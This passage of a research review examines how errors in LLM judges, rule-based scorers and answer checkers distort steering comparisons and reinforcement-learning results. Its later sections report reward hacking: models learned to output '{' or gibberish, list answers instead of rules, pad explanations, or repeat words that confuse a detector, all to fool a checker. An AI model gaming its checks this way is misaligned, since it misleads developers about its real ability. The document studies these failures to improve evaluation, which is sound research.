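In the first row, the apparent effect dropped from 9.3 points to 2.3, which is compatible with no effect. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8, so the discrepancy is unlikely to be due to chance. The second effect also shrank but stayed positive, and the third hardly changed. The scorer was therefore adequate for one comparison and misleading for another within the same experiment, on the same questions.

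These results do not rule out that expressing certainty affects the models, since the interval includes an increase of nearly eight points. The estimate is also fragile, because changing seven of the 600 labels behind it would bring it to zero.

Crayton then tried to correct the second comparison with a standard formula, using the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity in each condition from the first check. The correction reduced the effect from 11.3 points to 3.2. This overshot the 7.0 points obtained with Mistral's labels and was almost as far from that figure as the uncorrected effect. The corrected effect's interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so even its sign remained uncertain. Forty-eight responses per condition were far too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

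A bigger weakness is that both reference raters were language models, and Crayton collected no human labels. The two raters disagreed on only 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, but Kim and colleagues showed that models from different companies can make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. The study directly shows only that an automatic scorer and an LLM rater disagree more under some prompts than others. This is good evidence that a scorer with a high pooled F1 score can still distort a comparison, but weaker evidence about how the six models behaved.

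Mixed scorers, which combine rules with an LLM judge, have another source of error. In a separate sample of 550 deliberately difficult responses, F1 was 0.762 for the rules alone and 0.545 for the responses sent to the LLM judge. The judge received the harder cases, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. If steering makes more outputs ambiguous, more of them go to the judge, and the steered arm's overall error can change even though neither component has become less accurate.

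The measured gap also depends on the scorer. When Crayton had Claude Sonnet 5 label the same 288 responses, the gap between "Spontaneous" and "Soft cue" was 33.3 points, close to Mistral's 35.4 and far from the automatic scorer's 54.2. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes this as a general danger of using language models to label data in research. Each model makes different mistakes, and if those mistakes are related to the treatment, the estimated effect depends on which model the researcher chose.

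### False positives after detoxification

Researchers ran into a version of this problem before LLM judges were common. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic in three ways: removing toxic text from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs, and steering its activations with a small toxicity classifier. They measured the results with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, and asked people to rate samples.

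Toxicity scores fell sharply. But after the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the outputs that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Mentions of identity groups often caused these high scores. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The finding doesn't imply that detoxification made the classifier less accurate. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 both before and after detoxification.

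| Per 1,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Really toxic | 200 | 10 |
| Toxic and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Harmless but flagged | 16 | 20 |
| False positives among flagged outputs | 8% | 69% |
| Measured toxicity | 19.6% | 2.9% |

After steering, most of the flagged outputs are false positives because little real toxicity remains. The comparison between the arms is still sound, with a measured drop of 16.7 points against a true drop of 19. This matches what Welbl and colleagues found, since average human ratings also improved, broadly in line with the automatic scores.

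Evaluator error causes trouble when comparing two strong methods. If they leave 1.0% and 0.5% of outputs toxic, the measured rates in this example differ by only 0.44 points. A method that mentions gay people slightly more often could easily get a worse score while producing less toxic text. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubted that pushing the scores lower would achieve anything.

They also compared prompts taken from tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English. After the heaviest filtering of the training data, the classifier flagged at least one toxic continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. People rated the two sets about equally toxic, averaging 0.02 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch is hard to quantify because the human ratings cover only 100 samples per group and are a different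 statistic from the automatic ones. It still suggests that the gap in the automatic scores came at least partly from the classifier, which was already known to score African-American English as more toxic.

### Judging successive versions of an agent

The largest study of differential error, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), concerns software agents. It uses a fixed judge to compare an old and a new version of an agent. This comparison has the same form as a steering comparison, although updating an agent is not steering in the usual sense. The study used 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in public code. Running the code's tests shows whether each fix works. Three LLM judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) saw the bug report and the proposed fix for 250 bugs but could not run the tests.

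For a typical submission, two of the three judges accepted about 66% of the fixes that failed the tests, and the third accepted 40%. On the same bug, the judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a strong agent than one from a weak agent. The correlation between an agent's success rate and this extra leniency averaged 0.82 across the judges. Li later found the same pattern in eight submissions built on a different agent framework.

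A judge's error rates can differ between two versions for two reasons, which Li tries to separate. One is task mix, meaning that the versions succeed on different tasks. In a refusal experiment, for example, suppose a judge has no false positives and recognizes 95% of refusals to requests about weapons, but only 70% of refusals to medical questions, because those refusals are more indirect.

| Per 100 prompts | Unsteered | Steered |
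|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests refused | 40 | 40 |
| Medical questions refused | 0 | 20 |
| True refusals | 40 | 60 |
| Refusals the judge finds | 38 | 52 |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The measured effect is 14 points instead of 20, and the judge's overall sensitivity has dropped, although it scores each kind of refusal the same way in both arms. The other possibility is agent-specific error, where the judge scores outputs from the two versions differently even when the task and true outcome are the same.

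To estimate the task-mix part, Li predicted each version's judged success rate from the judge's verdicts on other agents' fixes for the same bugs, matched by test result. Li counted whatever the prediction didn't explain as agent-specific. Over 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the task-mix part (which includes ordinary shrinkage) averaged 3.5 points in size, and the agent-specific part averaged 6.4. The prediction is imperfect, so some of the 6.4 points may be due to the tasks. But in Li's simulations, a judge whose accuracy varied only by bug rarely produced errors this large.

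The total error averaged only 3.8 points, less than the agent-specific part, because the two parts often had opposite signs. New versions tended to be better than old ones. Shrinkage made their improvement look about 4 points smaller on average, and the judges' changing error rates made it look 6.8 points larger, so the net effect was to overstate it by 2.8 points. This partial cancellation was luck and may not happen in another experiment.

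On SWE-bench, judge error had a moderate effect on decisions about which version is better. The judge and the tests led to the same conclusion in 49 of the 60 cases. In eight, the judge found a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests detected. It never rated a version clearly better when the tests showed it to be clearly worse. However, two of the judges greatly overstated the difference between two configurations of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put the change in success rate at +8.0 and +9.6 points, while the tests put it at −0.4.

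A clear reversal did occur on another benchmark, τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. On its retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's, based on the final state of the store's database. But GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

The likely reason is that Claude habitually broke a store rule that forbids agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. It did this in every conversation, while only 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained such a turn. The benchmark's score doesn't depend on this rule, but the judge was told to check whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Even if the judge was right to enforce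 the rule, it was measuring a stricter property than the researcher intended, and the two agents differed in how often they broke that extra rule. Steering can easily cause the same problem, since it often changes a model's habits along with the target property.

Li's reference labels are imperfect as well. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of fixes that failed the tests but most of the judges accepted, it disputed the test result for 23.4% of them. Some of the judges' apparent leniency may therefore come from errors in the tests. Such errors probably don't explain the leniency towards strong agents, because disputed results were no more common among strong agents than among weak ones. Li also tested whether the agents' confident closing messages made the judges more lenient, but showing the judges those messages made no measurable difference to how many failed fixes they accepted.

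### Why rules are exposed too

Rule-based evaluators are subject to differential error, even though they have no bias about tone or toward their own writing. A rule responds to wording, and steering can change the wording without changing the property being measured.

The phrase list that Quan and colleagues tested gave a refusal rate of 28.5% when the true rate was 47%. If steering left the number of refusals unchanged but made the model more direct, so that the list detected 80% of them, the measured rate would rise to 39.6%. A researcher would report an 11-point increase in refusals, and rerunning the program would give the same result.

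Differences in wording between models cause the same problem. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, detect refusals by comparing the start of each response with a list of typical openings. They extended the list separately for each model, adding openings from refusals that a standard detector had missed. Suppose a single fixed list misses 20% of the refusals from one model but only 5% from another. If both models refuse 40% of requests, the measured refusal rates will be 32% and 38%.

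Training can also change a model's wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) counted refusals of harmless requests by several versions of the model Gemma, once by searching for refusal phrases and once with a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3. For the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, the phrase search gave 0.4% and the classifier 3.2%. For most of the fine-tuned versions, the phrase search gave the higher figure. In those cases, the increase in refusals from fine-tuning appears at least 2.8 points larger with the phrase search than with the classifier. According to the paper, this is because base models don't reliably use the standard refusal phrases. Without human labels, it isn't clear which method is more accurate, but at least one of them must have a different error for the base model than for these fine-tuned versions.

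Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that keyword matching did not count fewer refusals on average than a trained classifier, but the two methods differed by an average of 7 points per model. Differences that average out over many models can still distort a comparison between two of them.

Rule-based evaluators can reverse a comparison. Li also examined AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for web agents that has one rule-based evaluator and 14 based on language models. According to human experts, two of the agents were 9 points apart, and the rule-based evaluator ranked them in the opposite order. This was one of six comparisons for that evaluator, so it is weak evidence of how often rules fail in this way.

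Formulas are open to the same problem. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showed that manipulating the output of text simplification programs could greatly improve its grade level with only minor effects on two other automatic metrics. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic. In the earlier example of a 100-word text with 5 sentences, splitting every sentence in two lowers the grade from 9.91 to 6.01 with the same words. Shorter sentences may help some readers, but probably not by four school years. If steering makes a model write short, choppy sentences, they could account for most of the measured simplification.

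A rule is less likely to distort a steering comparison when the property it measures is closely tied to the wording. A program that looks for commas is safe because the comma is the property, so steering can't add one without the program finding it. A word count is nearly as safe, but a phrase list for refusals is much less safe. The formality formula is in between, because steering towards a casual style could change the tagger's error rate along with the score.

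## Measuring side effects, and training on the evaluator's score

A side effect is a change in a property that nobody asked the model to change, such as a rise in formality when the user only wanted a harder text. To find side effects, researchers have to score several properties of the same text, and an error in any of those scores can look like a side effect. Evaluator errors are more harmful when researchers also use the scores to select outputs or train a model, because a model can then learn to produce text that the evaluator scores wrongly.

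### Texts and requests as points

Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point with four coordinates, which are its rescaled scores for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length. A request to rewrite the text defines another point, the target. If $z_0$ is the source text, $z^*$ the target and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the target:

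$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

A rewrite can miss the target by going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, or by drifting in some other direction. To tell these apart, the benchmark splits the error into a part parallel to the requested movement and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^*-z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^*-\hat z)_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat z-z_0 \rVert}$$

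Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, and the rewrite raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.2. Difficulty is 0.1 below its target and formality is 0.2 above, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The rewrite moved the text a total distance of 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.36 = 0.55.

Miscalibration divides by the distance the user requested, while orthogonality divides by the distance the text moved. Orthogonality is therefore the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements. It depends only on direction, so a tiny drift can score as badly as a large one. A rewrite that moves directly opposite to the request has an orthogonality of 0, and so does one that copies the source.

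The main test has 2,048 requests, 32 for each of 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps. Each request changes three of the four properties by between 0.1 and 0.7 and leaves the fourth alone. Real users often want a text to be longer and more formal, but rarely shorter and more formal, so the benchmark spreads its targets evenly to give rare combinations the same weight as common ones. The prompts express the changes in words, such as "slightly" or "much" more formal, and tell the model to change nothing else. Since "more formal" doesn't specify an amount, Chang and colleagues sort the requested and measured changes into the same few bins before computing the error.

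### Side effects in the benchmark

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error of any model on a single attempt, at 0.429. Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452, and picking random levels for each property would give 0.770. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

Larger models were better at moving by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the change the model made. Moving in a random direction in a four-property space would give a median of about 0.91.

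When a prompt asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the requested changes in difficulty and formality were in the same direction, and 0.535 when they were in opposite directions, such as towards a harder but less formal text. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar gap.

Hard texts are often formal, so the link between difficulty and formality could come from the source texts. To test this, Chang and colleagues predicted the scores of Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites from the source text and the instruction, then examined the variation the predictions didn't explain. Many correlations between properties had the opposite sign in this remaining variation from the one they had in the source texts. This suggests that the model does more than carry over correlations from its sources, though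 the analysis was small and covered only one model.

Some of the link between the formality score and the reading grade is also hard to avoid in English. In one rewrite, the model replaced a reference to "x" with "the individual in question". This adds a noun, which raises the formality score, and long words, which raise the reading grade.

### How an evaluator can invent a side effect

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a result. Suppose a researcher replaces the formulas with an LLM judge that measures difficulty correctly but reads 30% of any change in difficulty as a change in formality. A user asks for a text that is 0.5 harder, and the model delivers exactly that without touching formality. The true change in the two properties is (0.5, 0), but the judge reports (0.5, 0.15). The steering error is 0.15 when it should be 0, and the orthogonality is

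$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.15^2}} \approx 0.29$$

The researcher would report a side effect that never happened. The researcher could also miss a real one. If the model had made the text 0.15 less formal, the judge's scores would have shown no change in formality, and the result would have looked perfect.

A judge like this can even reproduce the gap between matching and conflicting requests. Suppose a model always makes half of each requested change, whether each property is supposed to increase or decrease.

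| Difficulty, formality | Both up | One up, one down |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| True change | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Change the judge reports | (0.2, 0.26) | (0.2, −0.14) |
| True steering error | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Reported steering error | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The model is equally good at both kinds of request, but the judge makes it look worse at the conflicting one. The judge's error makes up for some of the missing formality when both properties should rise, but makes the shortfall look bigger when formality should fall.

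The 30% is invented, but the problem is plausible, given the halo effect described earlier. The formulas for difficulty and formality can't have this problem, because they count different things. This is probably the best reason to use rules in a benchmark of side effects.

### Selecting and training on the formulas

Chang and colleagues then tried to reduce the steering error. More detailed prompts lowered the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts per request, the model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt, so it can write texts with a low error but seldom does. Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median by at most 0.031.

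Reinforcement learning makes such outputs more common. The model generates many outputs, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. In this experiment, the score was the steering error, computed from the formulas. Training used 3,072 requests, each of which changed either reading difficulty or formality. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about 64 texts that the model had not seen.

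| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, to well below the best of 128 attempts. Orthogonality got slightly worse, but the figure from before training is misleadingly good because the untrained model copied the source word for word for 13.2% of the requests, which guarantees no side effects. The trained model stopped copying. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, close to the value of 1 for a model that leaves every text unchanged.

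The model in the last row of the table was trained on orthogonality, which doesn't penalise overshooting or going the wrong way, so training didn't discourage either. The model learned to keep its orthogonality close to zero, but its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than if it had done nothing.

Chang and colleagues also write that training helped the model control the two properties independently, because the difference in orthogonality between matching and conflicting requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap closed mainly because matching requests got worse, going from 0.216 to 0.322, while conflicting requests only fell from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap therefore does not by itself show better control, although copying may have made the earlier figures look better here too.

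### A rewrite full of filler words

One of the test texts is a news story about the singer Natalia Kills, who lost her job as a judge on a television talent show. The prompt asked for a much more informal version with no other changes. The untrained model copied the story. The trained model's version begins "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now" and continues in that style.

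The formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4. Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words, and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. Since the formula subtracts both percentages and halves the result, these two increases account for 8.6 of the 17.3 points. The filler words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which added 3.9 grade levels. Shorter words subtracted 1.2, so the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6. On the rescaled axes, formality ended up almost exactly on target and difficulty rose by 0.267, which accounts for all of the remaining steering error. The copied version had an error of 0.564.

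Most readers would agree that the new version is more informal, so the steering worked by the everyday meaning of "informal". Its success is harder to defend under the formula's definition of formality, which is independence from context. The formula counts "totally" as context-dependent because it is an adverb, but the word's meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking or when. The model lowered the formality score partly by adding words that the formula misclassifies.

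The side effect is questionable as well. The formula rates the rewrite nearly three school years harder than the original, but the rewrite consists of easy words in long, rambling sentences, which probably don't make it that much harder to read. So a rule can also produce a false side effect, here because the reading grade rose more than the difficulty did, not because one score leaked into another.

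Chang and colleagues give another example, which they chose because training had improved its side effects the most. The request was to make a post about a farewell party more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which alone added 7.1 grades. The trained model raised it to 1.4, which added about 3.5 grades, but also shortened the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracted 3.9. This is a success by the formula, and probably for a reader who has trouble with long sentences, but not for one who has trouble with long words.

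Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The natural way to tell hacking from steering is to measure the property again by some other means. If a model is trained to write more informally, for example, human readers or an evaluator not used in training should also find its text more informal. If only the trained score rises, the model has learned something about the scoring formula rather than about informality.

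The drop from 0.300 to 0.119 can't settle this, because the same formulas produced both the training and test scores. The earlier comparison between the formulas and an LLM judge can't settle it either, because it used rewrites from the untrained model. However, Chang and colleagues checked that rewrites were still versions of the source text, which rules out the crudest way of hacking the formulas.

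### Checking mathematical answers

Hacking is easier to recognise in mathematics, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on the evaluator. Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and returns 1 or 0. The checker can be rule-based or learned.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and learned evaluators on problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o provided the reference labels, which agreed well with human labels on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset. They tend to reject correct answers in unexpected formats, such as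 "3 hours" when the answer key has "180 minutes".

Stronger models were affected more because they solve harder problems, whose answers are often more complicated to write down. On general science questions, one of the checkers marked only 47% of the correct answers as correct.

Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer.

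They then fine-tuned the learned checker on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts, which made it more accurate. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. Training with this checker appeared to go well for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply, while the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, began to fall steeply. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted as a correct answer. The best version from that run scored 55.6 on the benchmarks, barely above training with the rules alone.

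To see how common such weaknesses are, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of learned checkers.

| Checker | Misleading opening | Empty symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, before fine-tuning | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model, after fine-tuning | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

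The table gives the share of fake answers that each checker accepted. The small model was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to learn how, so a training run without hacking doesn't prove that the checker is sound.

xVerify, which was the hardest to fool, gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning in writing first. A fake answer therefore has no chain of reasoning to derail. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout. They recommend rules wherever rules are accurate enough, and otherwise a combination of rules and a learned checker of this direct kind.

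### Rules that accept wrong answers

The rules in that study were safe to train on because nearly all their mistakes were rejections of correct answers. Other rules accept wrong answers, and models exploit those rules too.

Even widely used mathematics checkers apply very different rules. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning and ran them through four checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. One numeric rule also accepted answers that were off by one, but only when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The rule allows a fixed percentage of error, apparently about 0.01%, which equals 1 when the answer is 10,000.

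*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and the direction each one travels, and the model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tests whether the model's rule gives the right direction for every train. A model can pass without finding a general rule by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

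On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano did this 184 times and found a proper rule for only 3%. The full GPT-5 did it once, and models without this kind of reinforcement learning never did.

To confirm that the checker was the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with rewards from the original checker and the other with rewards from a stricter version. The stricter version renames the trains before testing the rule, so a list of names no longer works. With the original checker, reward and true performance separated at around step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the stricter checker, there was almost no gap. Both checkers are deterministic programs that anyone can read. Neither property prevented the model from exploiting the original, but being able to read the program made it easy to repair.

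In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately put common programming mistakes into checkers, such as accepting an answer if the right number appears anywhere in it. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of incorrect mathematics answers, 87% of incorrect tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 56% of incorrect programs. These rates only describe Ray's own bugs and test cases. A simple search that used no language model and kept whichever answer templates scored well reached an average reward of 0.967 on the mathematics problems, while only 15.4% of the answers were correct. Even a very basic optimizer can therefore exploit such a bug.

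Ray also tested a real checker, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 incorrect answers. In all ten, the correct number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, and some people would accept such answers. A stricter checker rejected all 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker accepted fewer answers overall and could parse fewer formats, but in this test both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers.

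In one experiment, a faulty rule did worse than an LLM judge. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action, by naming the features of the situation that led to the decision. The policies are small programs with 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. The faulty rule tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming every feature is always enough, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation named eight features when three were enough.

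| Source of the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.731 |
| Exact reward (average of two runs) | 0.871 |
| LLM judge | 0.865 |
| Faulty rule (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In the first of the two runs with the faulty rule, the final model scored 0.940 under that rule. The result for the LLM judge comes from one run with one judge. The harm from the faulty rule appeared in all ten repetitions with other software and models, but was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 points instead of 0.22.

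Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training by checking how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations. The faulty rule did so about 21% of the time and the judge 9%. The direction of the errors also mattered. The rule tended to overrate explanations, while the judge tended to underrate them slightly.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

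An evaluator's overall error rate poorly predicts what will happen in training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly just slowed learning, and so did wrongful rejections, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning. Another learned to repeat certain English words that confused the language detector.

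Wrongful acceptances were worse. When the checker accepted any roughly correct answer, the models soon gave only rough answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left the models nothing to learn from. Narrowing the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct value lowered the initial error rate but made the final result worse, most likely because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

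Another version of the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the model ended up solving 85.6% of the problems with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model that learned to say "Certainly" still did the arithmetic afterwards, but the one that learned to say "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the most important factors are how often the model already does whatever triggers the error and whether responses that do it are usually better or worse than average.

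Some wrongful acceptances are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8 points without affecting the model's real ability, apparently because the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. They also report that a model trained against an LLM judge ended up answering only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so it may not fully apply to other tasks.

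In the survey, rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while rules that test a stand-in for the real goal can err by accepting bad ones. The reading grade and the formality score are stand-ins, and their errors are easy to trigger because any model can split a sentence or add "like". The reasoning of Egashira and colleagues implies that training on the reading grade should lead to a plateau more often than a collapse, because shorter sentences usually make a text somewhat easier. The score would keep improving after the text had stopped getting easier to read.

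## How learned evaluators are validated and corrected

Researchers validate a learned evaluator by comparing its scores with human labels on a sample of outputs. With enough labels, they can also correct the rates computed from its scores. Many steering papers include such a check, but often with few outputs or only one rater.

### Collecting human labels

Human raters and the evaluator should use the same written definition of the property. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers models towards explaining concepts by analogy, 15 people rated the quality of the analogies using the evaluator's exact rubric. They didn't know which outputs came from the steered model. Raters who know this and expect steering to work may score the steered outputs too generously.

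The sample that people rate should cover every arm of the experiment. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a model that plays a user. For its check, six people rated each of 200 requests, written at four steering strengths including zero, for brevity, informality and information pacing.

Within each arm, the researcher should pick outputs at random. Suppose an evaluator flags 100 of 1,000 outputs as refusals, and people check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs. They find 45 refusals in the flagged sample and 5 in the unflagged sample, which looks like a sensitivity of 90%. But at those rates, the 100 flagged outputs contain about 90 refusals and the 900 unflagged outputs contain about 90 more, so the real sensitivity is about 50%. Weighting each group by its size corrects the estimate.

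Validating a judge on a small sample leaves its accuracy uncertain. *TrustMI* (2026), which steers how much assistants trust their users, compares a judge with human verdicts on 60 pairs of outputs and reports 78.3 ± 10.4% agreement. The true agreement could therefore be mediocre (68%) or good (89%), where guessing would give 50%. The sample also leaves out ties, which are probably the hardest pairs. The paper treats the result as validating the judge, but 60 pairs are too few to show that.

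At least two people should label each text, because a judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares its judge with one postgraduate student on 50 outputs. The agreement was about 0.70, which is hard to interpret because a second student's agreement with the first might have been 0.9 or 0.5.

In the user-simulator study, for example, the judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.439 with the average human rating of informality, compared with 0.798 for brevity. The study also reports Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several raters that runs from 0 to 1. Readers can use W to estimate the average correlation between two raters, and then use that to estimate how well one more person would match the average of the others.

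| Quality | Kendall's W | Two people (estimate) | One person and the average of five others (estimate) | Judge and the average of six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Informality | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Information pacing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The judge is therefore about as good as another person at rating informality. The low correlation mostly reflects disagreement among the people.

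The last step is to compare the errors in each arm. In the same study, the average human score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest strength, and the judge's average rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge scored the unsteered arm 0.60 points too low and the steered arm 0.38 points too low, so it overstated the effect by 0.22 points, or about 14%. That error is small relative to this effect, but it would matter when comparing two similar methods.

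A difference in error that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work that people had produced with GPT or Claude models. It scored the GPT work 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and the Claude work 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 has a p-value of 0.07, so it is compatible with both no bias and a bias of more than a third of a point. The judge's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.575 for image generation to 0.156 for inventing acronyms, so its agreement with people on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

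### What each agreement figure hides

As explained earlier, accuracy and kappa hide the direction of the errors, and kappa also changes with the mix of texts. F1 hides the direction too, and it ignores the texts that both the person and the evaluator label negative. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) compares GPT-4's labels with human ones on 1,200 statements and reports an F1 of 96.3% but a kappa of only 0.808. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the counts would be roughly these:

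| | GPT-4: positive | GPT-4: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human: positive | 932 | 36 |
| Human: negative | 36 | 196 |

GPT-4 would then be wrong about 4% of the positives and 16% of the negatives. Calculating F1 for the negative label instead would give 84.5% from the same data.

Correlation does not reveal constant errors. A judge that scores every text one point too high still correlates perfectly with the human ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation as a better measure of agreement between graders, but the version used in *MetaSteer*, ICC(3,1), also ignores a constant difference between raters. In a steering comparison, errors that vary between arms matter more than constant ones, and neither kind of correlation reveals them.

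Pooling the arms can also inflate a correlation. *From Geometry to Behavior* reports a correlation of 0.663 between the judge's scores and human ratings over 90 outputs. But the average human rating was 3.80 for prompted outputs, 3.16 for steered ones and 1.32 for literal explanations. Because of those differences, a judge that only detected whether a text contained an analogy could correlate fairly well with the human ratings, even if it could not tell good analogies from bad ones. When the arms are very similar, the correlation can be misleadingly low. The paper gives this as the reason for its lowest correlation, 0.502 for Llama 3.1 8B, where steering had little effect.

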